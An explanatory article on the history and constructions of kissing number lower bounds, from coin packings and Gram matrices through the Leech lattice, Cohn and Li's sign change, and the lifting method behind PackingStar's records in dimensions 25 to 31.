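# The kissing number lower bounds found by PackingStar, dimension by dimension

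## What a kissing number record is

The kissing number of a dimension is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch one central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Mathematicians know its exact value in only six dimensions. In every other dimension they have a lower bound, which is the largest number anyone has managed to fit, and a proven upper bound. A record is an improvement to the lower bound. *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes PackingStar, a program that learns by trial and reward, and uses it to raise the record in every dimension from 25 to 31. Other researchers beat all seven of those records in 2026.

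### Coins, balls and angles

Six coins fit around a coin of the same size, each touching its two neighbours, so there is no room for a seventh. In three dimensions, twelve balls fit around a central one with gaps between them, and it is hard to tell by eye whether rearranging them could make room for a thirteenth. Isaac Newton and the astronomer David Gregory are said to have disagreed about this in 1694, with Newton arguing for 12, though Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover New Way for Spheres to ‘Kiss’* treats the story as possibly apocryphal. Newton was right, and MathWorld's *Kissing Number* credits the first generally accepted proof to Kurt Schütte and Bartel van der Waerden, who published it in 1953.

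The kissing number K(n) is the largest number of non-overlapping unit spheres (spheres of radius 1) that can touch one central unit sphere in n-dimensional space. For example, K(2) = 6 and K(3) = 12. The problem can be restated in terms of angles, so we don't need to picture the spheres in dimensions such as n = 25, where nobody can.

Put the centre of the central sphere at the origin. A unit sphere that touches it has its own centre at distance 2, so that centre is 2x for some vector x of length 1. Two touching spheres with directions x and y do not overlap exactly when their centres are at least 2 apart, which means |2x − 2y| ≥ 2, or |x − y| ≥ 1. Squaring gives

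|x − y|² = |x|² + |y|² − 2⟨x, y⟩ = 2 − 2⟨x, y⟩ ≥ 1,

and this holds exactly when ⟨x, y⟩ ≤ 1/2. Here ⟨x, y⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For two unit vectors it equals the cosine of the angle between them, so the condition is an angle of at least 60 degrees. A kissing configuration is a set of unit vectors in which every two different vectors have cosine at most 1/2, and K(n) is the size of the largest one in n dimensions. (A stricter limit α in place of 1/2 gives the generalized kissing number K(n, α).)

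The six coins pass the test. Their directions lie at 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees, so the cosine is 1/2 between neighbours, which is exactly the limit, −1/2 between coins two places apart, and −1 between opposite coins. Seven coins fail because the seven angles between neighbouring directions add up to 360 degrees, so at least one angle is about 51.4 degrees or less, and its cosine is at least 0.62, above the limit of 1/2.

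The twelve balls correspond to the vectors with two entries equal to 1 or −1 and one entry equal to 0. There are three places for the zero and four choices of signs, which gives twelve vectors, each of squared length 2. The inner product of any two different vectors is at most 1, so the cosine of the angle between them is at most 1/2. The twelve points are the corners of a cuboctahedron.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

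That list of twelve vectors proves that K(3) is at least 12. A lower bound is a number of spheres, with an explicit configuration to show that they fit. The true kissing number may be larger.

The same construction works in five dimensions, using every vector with two entries equal to 1 or −1 and three zeros. There are ten ways to place the nonzero entries and four ways to choose their signs, which makes 40 vectors. If two different vectors have their nonzero entries in the same two places, they differ in at least one sign, so their inner product is 0 or −2. If they have only one nonzero place in common, it is 1 or −1, and if they have none, it is 0. Since every vector has squared length 2 and no two different vectors have an inner product greater than 1, K(5) ≥ 40.

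Longer lists need a computer, but the method is the same. A configuration of 200,000 vectors has about 20 billion pairs. In *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32-35 and 37-39* (2026), Lin describes a program that builds every vector with whole-number coordinates and accepts a pair if ⟨x, y⟩ ≤ 0 or 4⟨x, y⟩² ≤ |x|²|y|². This is equivalent to the 1/2 condition but avoids square roots, so there is no rounding error. The checks for all seven dimensions took about five minutes in total on a 15-core laptop.

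Some configurations have no such convenient coordinates. Takhanov and Yun (2026), in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31*, rotate part of a configuration by a numerically found matrix, so they must bound the rounding error rigorously to prove that every cosine is at most 1/2. Cohn and Li (2024), in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions*, proved their bounds by hand and supplied coordinates and checking code only as a second safeguard.

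An upper bound is a number that no configuration can exceed. A list cannot establish one, because it takes a proof that covers every possible arrangement, like the one above for seven coins. The reference page *Kissing number in dimension 5* traces the bound's slow decline in five dimensions from 48, which H. S. M. Coxeter's 1963 work gave, through 46 and 45 to 44. The calculation behind the last step gave 44.998, which means a bound of 44 because a kissing number is whole. Nobody has found a configuration of 41 vectors in five dimensions or proved that none exists.

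Where the two bounds meet, the problem is solved. Takhanov (2026), in *Latin cubes of order 4 and 4320-point quaternionic constructions in R^16*, gives the complete list:

| Dimension | Kissing number | Who proved that no more fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | elementary |
| 2 | 6 | elementary |
| 3 | 12 | Schütte and van der Waerden |
| 4 | 24 | Musin |
| 8 | 240 | Levenshtein; independently, Odlyzko and Sloane |
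| 24 | 196,560 | Levenshtein; independently, Odlyzko and Sloane |

In other dimensions, the gap between the lower and upper bounds can be wide. Cohn and Li's table gives bounds of 306 and 363 in dimension 9, 1,154 and 2,064 in dimension 13, and 5,730 and 10,978 in dimension 17. A record alone is therefore not evidence that a configuration is the best possible.

It is less clear whether a record's age is evidence that it is exact. The lower bounds in dimensions 5, 6 and 7 date from the nineteenth century, and Takhanov considers their long survival a good reason to conjecture that they are exact. Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, took a different view of dimensions 17 to 21, where the bounds had stood since 1967 when he and Li raised them. "We were just stuck," he told Quanta Magazine. The two opinions are compatible, because the lower bound of 40 in dimension 5 is at most 4 too low, while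 the gap between the lower and upper bounds in dimensions 17 to 21 is several thousand spheres.

Rigidity does not prove that a record is the maximum. In dimension 16, the record of 4,320 spheres dates from 1959, and Takhanov has now built 4,072,728,621 geometrically different arrangements of that size. Each is jammed, meaning the spheres cannot move continuously except by rotating the whole arrangement together, but a larger arrangement of another shape could still exist.

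### The Gram matrix

Rotating a configuration changes its coordinates but not the angles between its vectors. The Gram matrix records only these angles, as a table of all pairwise cosines with ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ in row i and column j. It determines the configuration up to rotation and reflection. PackingStar builds such tables rather than lists of coordinates. Most tables of numbers do not come from any set of vectors, so it helps to see in a small case how a table can fail to.

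Take three unit vectors. The first and second are 60 degrees apart, and so are the second and third. Leave the cosine c between the first and third open:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 1 | 1/2 | c |
| **x₂** | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **x₃** | c | 1/2 | 1 |

The squared length of the vector a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ is the sum of all the products aᵢaⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩, so this sum is never negative, whatever the numbers a₁, a₂, a₃. Mathematicians call a symmetric matrix with this property positive semidefinite. In the example, the determinant is (1 − c)(c + 1/2), and the matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when c lies between −1/2 and 1. If c were −1, the first and third vectors would point in opposite directions, and no vector is within 60 degrees of both.

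The other condition concerns the rank, the number of independent rows, which equals the dimension of the space the vectors span. When c = −1/2, the determinant is zero and the rank is 2, so the three vectors lie in a plane, at three consecutive corners of the hexagon. When c is above −1/2, up to the kissing limit of 1/2, the rank is 3, so the vectors span three dimensions.

In general, the Gram matrix of a kissing configuration in n dimensions is symmetric and positive semidefinite, has rank at most n, and has 1s on its diagonal and entries of at most 1/2 elsewhere. Conversely, as Ma and colleagues point out, every matrix that meets these conditions comes from such a configuration. Finding m spheres that fit is therefore equivalent to filling in an m-by-m matrix so that it meets these conditions.

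Positive semidefiniteness also gives upper bounds. When every a is 1, the condition is that the entries of the table add up to at least zero. If N unit vectors have pairwise cosines of −1/2 or less, the entries add up to at most N − N(N − 1)/2, which is zero for N = 3 and negative for larger N. There can therefore be at most three such vectors in any dimension.

A kissing configuration is rational if all its pairwise cosines are rational numbers. The twelve-ball cuboctahedron arrangement is rational, with cosines −1, −1/2, 0 and 1/2, although the coordinates of its unit vectors involve √2. Twelve balls can also sit at the corners of a regular icosahedron, but the cosines are then −1 and ±1/√5 (about ±0.447), so the configuration is not rational and the outer balls do not touch one another. The rational and overall records differ in dimension 13, where PackingStar's arrangement of 1,146 spheres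 beat the previous rational best of 1,130 but not the overall record of 1,154.

Rational cosines make the search easier because a program can choose each entry of the table from a short list. Ma and colleagues observe that large kissing configurations often have only a few distinct cosines. However, a search of this kind cannot reach configurations with other angles, such as those that Cohn and Li built in dimensions n = 19, 20 and 21, which contain the irrational cosine √(2/n).

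### The Leech lattice and its shell

A lattice is a regular grid of points that contains the sum and the difference of any two of its members. John Leech described one in 24 dimensions in 1967. It has 196,560 shortest nonzero vectors, which form the Leech shell when scaled to length 1.

The shortest vectors of any lattice form a kissing configuration. If x and y are different shortest vectors, of length r, then x − y is a nonzero lattice vector, so its length is at least r. Scaling r to 1 gives the condition |x − y| ≥ 1 from the coin problem. In the Leech shell, the cosines between different vectors are −1, −1/2, −1/4, 0, 1/4 and 1/2.

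So K(24) is at least 196,560. The matching upper bound came from a technique called linear programming, which Cohn and Elkies credit for the solutions in both dimension 8 and dimension 24. It extends the adding-up argument for Gram matrices. The technique uses a polynomial f(t) that is zero or negative for every t from −1 to 1/2 and is the sum of a positive constant c₀ and further terms. Each further term is a Gegenbauer polynomial with a non-negative coefficient, and its sum over all pairs of vectors in any configuration is never negative. For N vectors, the sum of f(⟨x, y⟩) over all ordered pairs, including each vector paired with itself, is therefore at least c₀N². It is also at most N·f(1), because only the self-pairs can contribute anything positive. Hence N ≤ f(1)/c₀. In dimension 24, a suitable f is zero at exactly the six cosines of the Leech shell, and f(1)/c₀ is 196,560.

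Appending zeros to the vectors of the Leech shell gives a kissing configuration in any higher dimension, so 196,560 is a lower bound in every dimension above 24. According to Takhanov and Yun, the strongest constructions in dimensions 25 to 31 keep most of the shell and replace or add vectors that point partly or wholly into the new dimensions.

### Record tables

New bounds appear in scattered papers, and the field depends on a few people to collect them. John Conway and Neil Sloane printed the classical table in their book on sphere packings, first published in 1988. The survey *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025) includes an updated version and refers readers to Cohn's table for the latest records. The January 2024 copy of that table in MIT's archive, *Table of kissing number bounds* (Cohn, 2024), lists the best known lower and upper bounds in dimensions 1 to 48. Cohn also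 maintains a live page with a reference for each bound.

*Table of spherical codes* (Cohn, 2024) is a companion list for other angles. It covers sets of up to 1,024 points in up to 32 dimensions, which Cohn describes in the abstract as the best "I am aware of". A record in these tables is the best configuration known to the person who keeps them. Visitors to the live version of Cohn's table can upload improvements.

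An entry usually begins with a paper posted online. In March, Ho (2026) proved in *A new lower bound for the kissing number in 19 dimensions* that K(19) is at least 11,948, and wrote out the error-correcting code used in the construction so that others could rebuild it. The values that MathWorld took from Cohn's table for August 2026 include Ho's number but still show 593 in dimension 11 and 840 in dimension 12, though papers from June had reported 604 and 841.

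The newest record can therefore be missing from a table, or its dimension can be outside the table's range. Kamenetsky (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61*, notes that published tables traditionally stop at dimension 48 and resume at 64. For dimensions 56 to 61, Kamenetsky could compare with only one earlier source, a code repository. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, compare each of their nineteen new bounds with the best public value they had recorded between 24 and 27 September 2026. Their bound for dimension 25 is higher than that value by one sphere.

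## The records from 1967 to 2025, and the claim of six advances in fifty years

In 1967, the year John Leech described his lattice, he also used it to set lower bounds in the dimensions just below 24. Any subset of a kissing configuration is itself a kissing configuration, so Leech took cross sections of the 24-dimensional shell, keeping only the vectors in a chosen subspace of lower dimension. The bounds were 5,346 in dimension 17, 7,398 in dimension 18, 10,668 in dimension 19, 17,400 in dimension 20, 27,720 in dimension 21, 49,896 in dimension 22 and 93,150 in dimension 23. Nobody improved on any of them until 2024.

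### Spheres from codes

Cohn and Li give a second description of Leech's configurations in dimensions 19 to 21 that is easier to check by hand, and they later altered it to get larger configurations than Leech's. The description starts from a binary code, a list of strings of 0s and 1s called codewords. Each codeword here has exactly eight 1s, and any two codewords differ in at least eight places, so they have 1s in common in at most four places.

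For a code of length n, the configuration consists of two kinds of vector:

- vectors with two entries equal to 2 or −2 and zeros elsewhere
- vectors with entries 1 or −1 in the eight places where some codeword has a 1, zeros elsewhere, and an even number of minus signs

All the vectors have squared length 8, so a cosine of at most 1/2 means an inner product of at most 4. Two vectors built on different codewords overlap in at most four places, and each place contributes at most 1. Two vectors built on the same codeword differ in at least two signs, because both have an even number of minuses, so their inner product is at most 6 − 2 = 4. A vector with two nonzero entries has an inner product of at most 2 + 2 = 4 with a vector built on a codeword, and at most 4 with another vector that has two nonzero entries.

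There are 4 × n(n − 1)/2 vectors of the first kind. Each codeword gives 128 of the second kind, since half of the 256 ways to choose eight signs have an even number of minus signs. In dimension 21 the code has 210 codewords, so the total is 840 + 26,880 = 27,720, which is Leech's number.

The codes come from a set of 759 codewords of length 24. Keeping only the codewords with a 0 in a chosen place, then deleting that place, gives a code one place shorter. Repeating this step leaves 210 codewords at length 21, 130 at length 20 and 78 at length 19. The recipe does not recover all of Leech's bounds. In dimension 22, for example, it gives 43,164, while Leech's bound is 49,896.

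Leech and Neil Sloane used error-correcting codes more widely in a 1971 paper, which included the rational arrangement of 1,130 spheres in dimension 13 that PackingStar later beat. Their bounds of 306 in dimension 9 and 2,564 in dimension 15 were still the best known in 2025.

Little changed in the next two decades. In February 1992, Scientific American printed a table of bounds for dimensions 1 to 24, which Radcliffe transcribed for an internet collection of puzzles. The table still lists 1,130 in dimension 13 and 2,564 in dimension 15. From dimension 17 upward it has Leech's 1967 numbers, except for 10,688 in dimension 19, which looks like a misprint for 10,668.

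In 1999, Victor Zinoviev and Thomas Ericson raised the bound from 1,130 to 1,154 in dimension 13 and from 1,582 to 1,606 in dimension 14. Ma and colleagues describe the arrangement in dimension 13 as the 1971 one with some of the spheres slightly moved. The new positions make some of the cosines irrational, which is why dimension 13 has separate rational and overall records.

In 2011, Henry Cohn, Yang Jiao, Abhinav Kumar and Salvatore Torquato raised the bounds in dimensions 25 to 31. Kenz Kallal, Tomoka Kan and Eric Wang raised them again in 2016. Both groups did this by modifying the Leech shell.

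### Ganzhinov's symmetric configurations

Below dimension 16, no lower bound improved for more than twenty years after Zinoviev and Ericson's paper. Mikhail Ganzhinov's *Highly symmetric lines* (2022) then raised three bounds, from 500 to 510 in dimension 10, from 582 to 592 in dimension 11, and from 1,606 to 1,932 in dimension 14.

Ganzhinov started with symmetry, applying every member of a finite group of rotations and reflections to one line through the origin. Most lines have a very large number of images, many of them close together. But if a large part of the group leaves a line in place, the line has few images, and they tend to be well spread out.

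A simple example is the regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron, which has 12 corners in 11 dimensions. The Mathieu group M₁₂ consists of 95,040 permutations of 12 objects, so it can permute the corners. The permutations that fix one corner form the group M₁₁, which has 7,920 members. The line through the center and a corner therefore has 95,040 / 7,920 = 12 images, one for each corner. The method is to look for groups and lines that give far more images than this while keeping them at least 60 degrees apart.

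In dimension 14, the largest symmetric set that Ganzhinov started from has 1,512 vectors, fewer than the 1,606 already known. Ganzhinov filled the gaps in it with vectors from two smaller symmetric sets, of 56 and 126 vectors. Adding 2 × 56 vectors gave 1,624, and adding 2 × 126 gave 1,764, both already above the old record. The final configuration has 1,932 vectors, a gain of 326, or about 20 percent. This was the largest proportional improvement in any dimension below 25 between 1999 and 2025. The gains in dimensions 10 and 11 were ten spheres each.

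### Cohn and Li's change of signs

In 2024, Cohn and Li raised the lower bounds to 5,730 in dimension 17 (up 384), 7,654 in dimension 18 (up 256), 11,692 in dimension 19 (up 1,024), 19,448 in dimension 20 (up 2,048) and 29,768 in dimension 21 (up 2,048). Quanta Magazine called the result "the first progress in decades on important cases" of the problem.

It began with the question of what happens to the code construction described above if every vector with eight nonzero entries has an odd number of minus signs instead of an even number. The spheres still fit, because two different sign patterns with an odd number of minus signs also differ in at least two places, and the number of spheres stays the same. The two configurations differ by more than their orientation, however. In the even version, the sum of two vectors always belongs to the configuration if its squared length is 8, but in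 the odd version it may not.

The odd version also has room for more spheres. In dimension 21, one can be added at the vector whose entries are all √(8/21), or about 0.617, which has squared length 8. The closest vectors in the odd configuration have seven entries equal to 1 and one equal to −1. Their inner product with the new vector is 6 × 0.617, or about 3.70, which is under the limit of 4, so the sphere fits. The vectors with two nonzero entries are further away, with an inner product of at most 2.47. The same sphere would not fit in the even configuration, which contains vectors with eight entries equal to 1. Their inner product with the new vector is 8 × 0.617, or about 4.94, so the new sphere would overlap an old one.

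This adds one sphere. To add more, Cohn and Li changed the signs of some entries of the new vector, using only sign patterns with an even number of minus signs in the eight places of every codeword. The old vectors have an odd number there, so an old and a new vector must differ in sign in at least one of those places. Their inner product is therefore again at most 6√(8/n), which is no more than 4 when n is at least 18.

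The new vectors must also keep clear of one another. If two of them have sign patterns that differ in d places, their inner product is

(n − d) × 8/n − d × 8/n = 8 − 16d/n,

which is at most 4 exactly when d is at least n/4. So the question becomes how many suitable sign patterns there are in which any two differ in at least a quarter of the places. Cohn and Li took them from the Golay code, which has 4,096 codewords of length 24, any two of which differ in at least eight places. Shortening it gives 2,048 patterns of length 21 that differ in at least six places, 2,048 patterns of length 20 that differ in at least five, and 1,024 patterns of length 19 that differ in at least five. These are the numbers of spheres they added in those dimensions.

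Dimensions 17 and 18 needed another approach because the code construction gives too few spheres there. Cohn and Li started from the odd version of the 4,320-sphere arrangement in dimension 16. In dimension 17 they added 1,024 vectors that point partly into the new dimension and two that point straight along it, for a total of 5,346, the same as Leech's. A computer check of every hole between the spheres in Leech's configuration found none deep enough for another sphere. The odd configuration does have deep enough holes, at points whose first sixteen coordinates are 2/3 or −2/3 and whose last coordinate is √8/3 or −√8/3. Not all of these points can be used, because some are too close together. Cohn and Li showed that at most 192 fit on each side of the 16-dimensional space, and that both sides can have 192 at once, which gives the extra 384.

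Mathematicians already knew that dimension 16 has more than one arrangement of 4,320 spheres, but as far as Cohn and Li knew, nobody had used the others to build anything larger. Leech's bounds thus stood for 57 years although the ingredients needed to beat them were familiar. Cohn and Li also considered dimension 22 a reasonable target for the same method, but they did not improve the bound there.

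### AlphaEvolve's extra sphere

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and repeatedly improve them. Its results included a configuration of 593 spheres in dimension 11, one more than Ganzhinov's 592. *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, an article from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, contrasts the single bound found by AI with Ganzhinov's three.

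Ma and colleagues think AlphaEvolve probably reached 593 spheres by adjusting the coordinates of the known arrangement of 592. They object that the result has no clear geometric structure and does not carry over to other dimensions. They were presenting a rival system, and they are guessing at how AlphaEvolve found the arrangement. Their objections do not affect the bound, which requires only a valid list of vectors.

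### The bounds in mid-2025

The table below gives the best known bounds in mid-2025, a few months before the PackingStar paper. The entries for dimensions 1 to 24 follow a June 2025 copy of Wikipedia's *Kissing number problem*. The lower bounds for dimensions 25 to 31 are those Ma and colleagues list as the previous best. Wikipedia's list of upper bounds stops at dimension 24.

| Dimension | Lower bound | Upper bound | Lower bound dates from |
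|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | classical |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | classical |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | classical |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | classical |
| 5 | 40 | 44 | 19th century |
| 6 | 72 | 77 | 19th century |
| 7 | 126 | 134 | 19th century |
| 8 | 240 | 240 | 19th century |
| 9 | 306 | 363 | 1971 |
| 10 | 510 | 553 | 2022 |
| 11 | 593 | 868 | 2025 |
| 12 | 840 | 1,355 | 1971 |
| 13 | 1,154 | 2,064 | 1999 |
| 14 | 1,932 | 3,174 | 2022 |
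| 15 | 2,564 | 4,853 | 1971 |
| 16 | 4,320 | 7,320 | 1959 |
| 17 | 5,730 | 10,978 | 2024 |
| 18 | 7,654 | 16,406 | 2024 |
| 19 | 11,692 | 24,417 | 2024 |
| 20 | 19,448 | 36,195 | 2024 |
| 21 | 29,768 | 53,524 | 2024 |
| 22 | 49,896 | 80,810 | 1967 |
| 23 | 93,150 | 122,351 | 1967 |
| 24 | 196,560 | 196,560 | 1967 |
| 25 | 197,048 | – | 2016 |
| 26 | 198,512 | – | 2016 |
| 27 | 199,976 | – | 2016 |
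| 28 | 204,368 | – | 2016 |
| 29 | 208,272 | – | 2016 |
| 30 | 219,984 | – | 2016 |
| 31 | 232,874 | – | 2016 |

The relative gap between the lower and upper bounds is widest in dimensions 18 and 19, where the upper bound is more than twice the lower bound even after Cohn and Li's improvements. In dimension 23, the upper bound is only about 31 percent above the lower bound, which dates from 1967.

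The lower bound more than doubles between dimensions 23 and 24 but rises by only 488 between dimensions 24 and 25, because the Leech shell is exceptionally good for its dimension.

### Six advances, or seven

Accounts of PackingStar often present it as ending a long period of almost no progress. In one version, mathematicians made only six substantive advances below dimension 32 in fifty years. The versions most directly traceable to the team give seven advances and no limit on the dimension.

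In *人工智能助力 中国团队攻克经典数学难题*, an article on the Shanghai academy's result for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Wang Chun (2026) wrote that there had been "仅7次实质性进展" ("only seven substantive advances") in the field over the past 50 years, with methods that were hard to transfer and reuse. Simon Wang, drawing on a Peking University video for the slide presentation *Kissing Number & PackingStar*, counted "only about 7 advances" in 50 years, each using a completely different mathematical method. Neither source lists the seven advances.

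Six of the papers described above raised a lower bound in a dimension below 32 after 1971 and before PackingStar, which matches the claimed count: Zinoviev and Ericson (1999); Cohn, Jiao, Kumar and Torquato (2011); Kallal, Kan and Wang (2016); Ganzhinov (2022); Cohn and Li (2024); and the AlphaEvolve paper (2025).

There are at least two ways to get from six to seven. One is to drop the limit on dimension and include *On Kissing Numbers in Dimensions 32 to 128* (Edel, Rains and Sloane, 1998), which used binary codes to set new records in that range. Another is to include Leech and Sloane's 1971 paper. Ma and colleagues mention its code techniques in their review of "the past half-century", although the paper was about 55 years old by early 2026. It is unclear which of these, if either, the team had in mind.

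The total depends on whether one counts papers or improved bounds. The same six papers contain 25 separate improvements to a lower bound: two in 1999, seven in 2011, seven in 2016, three in 2022, five in 2024 and one in 2025. These cover 16 different dimensions, because both papers on dimensions 25 to 31 improved the same seven bounds, Ganzhinov improved on Zinoviev and Ericson in dimension 14, and AlphaEvolve improved on Ganzhinov in dimension 11. PackingStar's results are usually counted by dimension, so its seven new bounds in dimensions 25 to 31 should be compared with the 25 earlier improvements. If papers are counted instead, PackingStar is one more advance after six.

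Six is also too low as a count of papers if anyone else raised a bound between 1971 and 1999. The 1992 table suggests that nobody did in most dimensions up to 24, where it has the same numbers that Leech and Sloane had reached by 1971. But its figure for dimension 11, 582, comes from none of the six papers, so if someone found it after 1976, it is a further advance within the fifty years. There may also have been earlier advances in dimensions 25 to 31, where John Conway and Sloane published lattices built up in layers in 1982, long before the 2011 paper.

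If "the field" means the whole kissing problem, seven is certainly too low. Proofs that no more spheres fit are also advances, and those that settled dimensions 8 and 24 in 1979 and dimension 4 in 2003 fall within the fifty years. Upper bounds also fell steadily. In 1992, the upper bound was 25 in dimension 4, 2,233 in dimension 13 and 12,215 in dimension 17, according to the table that Radcliffe transcribed. By mid-2025, these had fallen to 24, 2,064 and 10,978. Of the 19 dimensions up to 24 that were unsolved in 1992, the upper bound fell in all of them and the lower bound rose in nine.

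The claim that every advance used a completely different method is harder to defend. Ma and colleagues themselves write that the earlier records in dimensions 25 to 31 all came from a common template, so the 2011 and 2016 papers cannot count as two unrelated methods. If they are right about AlphaEvolve, its configuration of 593 spheres is an adjusted version of Ganzhinov's 592. Cohn and Li's configurations in dimensions 19 to 21 are Leech's with different signs and extra spheres. Methods have also carried over from one dimension to another. Leech got seven bounds from cross sections of one configuration, and Cohn and Li's change of signs worked in five different dimensions.

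Most of the six papers also came late in the fifty years. Only one appeared before 2011, and three appeared between 2022 and 2025, so new bounds were already coming more often when the PackingStar team published. Simon Wang says in his presentation that PackingStar broke "50-year-old records". That fits the rational arrangement in dimension 13, where the figure of 1,130 dated from 1971, but the seven records that PackingStar broke in dimensions 25 to 31 were only nine years old.

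## How dimensions 25 to 31 were built before PackingStar

Conway and Sloane's layered lattices of 1982 set records in dimensions 25 to 31, so the six papers counted above should be at least seven. Those records stood until Cohn, Jiao and colleagues raised all seven in *Rigidity of spherical codes* (2011). Their method replaces some vectors of the Leech shell with several copies that point partly into the new dimensions. Ma and colleagues call this method Leech lifting, and PackingStar's records in these dimensions depend on it.

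### Adding spheres to the whole shell

The 1982 record in dimension 25 was 196,656, only 96 more than the Leech shell in dimension 24. In suitable coordinates, the shell contains every vector with two entries equal to 1/√2 or −1/√2 and zeros elsewhere. The 96 extra vectors have the same form, with one nonzero entry in the new 25th place and the other in any of the first 24. By dimension 31 the record was 202,692, about 3 percent more than in dimension 24. Cohn and colleagues found it hard to believe that numbers growing this slowly were the best possible. They were studying which configurations are jammed, and in the record configurations some spheres could move while all the others stayed in place.

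The first constructions kept the whole shell of shortest vectors in the Leech lattice and looked for gaps beside it. Suppose the lattice is scaled so that these vectors have squared length 4, and let v be a lattice vector of squared length 6. The points (v/3, 1/√3) and (v/3, −1/√3) in 25 dimensions have length 1, because 6/9 + 1/3 = 1. If x is one of the shortest vectors, v − x is a nonzero lattice vector, so |v − x|² = 10 − 2⟨v, x⟩ is at least 4 and ⟨v, x⟩ is at most 3. The unit vector (x/2, 0) therefore has cosine at most 3/6 = 1/2 with either new point.

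Each v therefore makes room for two spheres. Any two of the chosen vectors must have an inner product of at most 1, or their spheres overlap. A computer search found 70 suitable vectors, which gives 196,560 + 140 = 196,700 spheres. Linear programming gives an upper bound of 280 vectors, so this method cannot produce more than 197,120 spheres. Cohn and colleagues did better by first removing part of the shell.

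### The lifting construction

Takhanov and Yun illustrate the idea with a hexagon of six unit vectors, spaced 60 degrees apart around the equator of a sphere. They replace every second vector with two copies, one tilted up and one tilted down by about 35 degrees. The resulting nine vectors are still at least 60 degrees apart, so the number of spheres rises from six to nine. Two neighbouring vectors could not both be replaced, because their upward copies would be only about 48 degrees apart.

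For the Leech shell, write the space as 24 + d dimensions, so that each vector is a pair with one component in the 24 old dimensions and one in the d new ones. The construction needs two things:

- lifted subsets S₁, S₂, and so on, which are disjoint sets of Leech shell vectors, each with pairwise cosines of at most 1/4
- a kissing configuration in d dimensions, divided into parts T₁, T₂, and so on, where different vectors in the same part have a cosine of at most −1/2

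No cosine in the Leech shell lies strictly between 1/4 and 1/2, so a lifted subset is a set of spheres in the shell that do not touch one another. A part has at most three vectors, by the adding-up argument for Gram matrices. Three vectors in a part form an equilateral triangle around the origin, and two are in practice opposite.

Now remove every x in Sᵢ from the shell and put in the vectors (√(2/3) x, √(1/3) t), one for each t in Tᵢ. They have length 1 because 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. The inner product of two lifted vectors is 2/3 of the cosine between their Leech components plus 1/3 of the cosine between their new components. That leaves six cases to check:

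| Pair of vectors | Largest possible cosine |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the same x | 2/3 + (1/3)(−1/2) = 1/2 |
| Different x in the same subset, same t | (2/3)(1/4) + 1/3 = 1/2 |
| Different x in the same subset, different t | (2/3)(1/4) + (1/3)(−1/2) = 0 |
| Vectors from different subsets | (2/3)(1/2) + (1/3)(1/2) = 1/2 |
| A lifted vector and an unlifted one | √(2/3) × 1/2 ≈ 0.408 |
| Two unlifted vectors | 1/2 |

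The first case uses the condition on the parts, and the second uses the condition on the lifted subsets. If two vectors in a subset had a cosine of 1/2, the second case would give a cosine of 2/3, and the spheres would overlap. In the fourth case, the subsets and the parts are both disjoint, so the Leech components differ and the new components differ. Each pair of components therefore has a cosine of at most 1/2. The last case is the kissing condition for the Leech shell.

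In the fifth case, there is always a gap between a lifted sphere and an unlifted one. Cohn and colleagues pointed out that the new configurations are therefore not jammed either, and Takhanov and Yun used this slack in 2026.

If a part is a triangle, the multipliers must be 2/3 and 1/3. To see why, let the lifted vectors be (√(1 − h²) x, h t) for some height h. The first case requires 1 − 3h²/2 ≤ 1/2, so h² is at least 1/3. The second requires 1/4 + 3h²/4 ≤ 1/2, so h² is at most 1/3. For an opposite pair, the first condition weakens to 1 − 2h² ≤ 1/2, and any h² from 1/4 to 1/3 works.

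Each x in Sᵢ leaves the shell once and comes back as |Tᵢ| vectors, a net gain of |Tᵢ| − 1. The total is therefore

K(24 + d) ≥ 196,560 + Σ (|Tᵢ| − 1)|Sᵢ|.

The theorem in the 2011 paper omits the 196,560, but the table of results includes it.

### Dimension 25 by hand

The only unit vectors in a single new dimension are 1 and −1. They form an opposite pair, so there is one part, T₁ = {1, −1}, and one lifted subset. *Improved Lower Bounds for Kissing Numbers in Dimensions 25 Through 31* (Kallal, Kan and Wang, 2016) gives the largest subset known before PackingStar, which has 488 vectors.

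Removing these 488 vectors from the shell leaves 196,072. Each removed vector x is replaced by two vectors, (0.816x, 0.577) and (0.816x, −0.577), which adds 976 and brings the total to 197,048.

Two copies of the same vector have a cosine of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so they are about 70.5 degrees apart. Two different lifted vectors have a cosine of at most 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2 if they are on the same side, and at most 1/6 − 1/3 = −1/6 if they are on opposite sides.

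### Triangles and opposite pairs

With more new dimensions, the bound also depends on how the small configuration is divided. If every lifted subset has the same size s, the bound is 196,560 plus s times the weight Σ(|Tᵢ| − 1), which is the number of vectors in the small configuration minus the number of parts Tᵢ. Six vectors have weight 4 when divided into two triangles but only 3 when divided into three pairs, so using as many triangles as possible gives a larger bound.

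Cohn and colleagues used well-known configurations of 2, 6, 12, 24, 40, 72 and 126 vectors in one to seven dimensions, respectively. Those in two, four and six dimensions divide into regular hexagons, each made up of two triangles. In three, five and seven dimensions, they applied this division to a cross section one dimension lower and grouped the remaining vectors into opposite pairs.

| Dimension | Vectors in the small configuration | Triangles | Opposite pairs | Weight |
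|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 26 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 27 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 28 | 24 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| 29 | 40 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| 30 | 72 | 24 | 0 | 48 |
| 31 | 126 | 24 | 27 | 75 |

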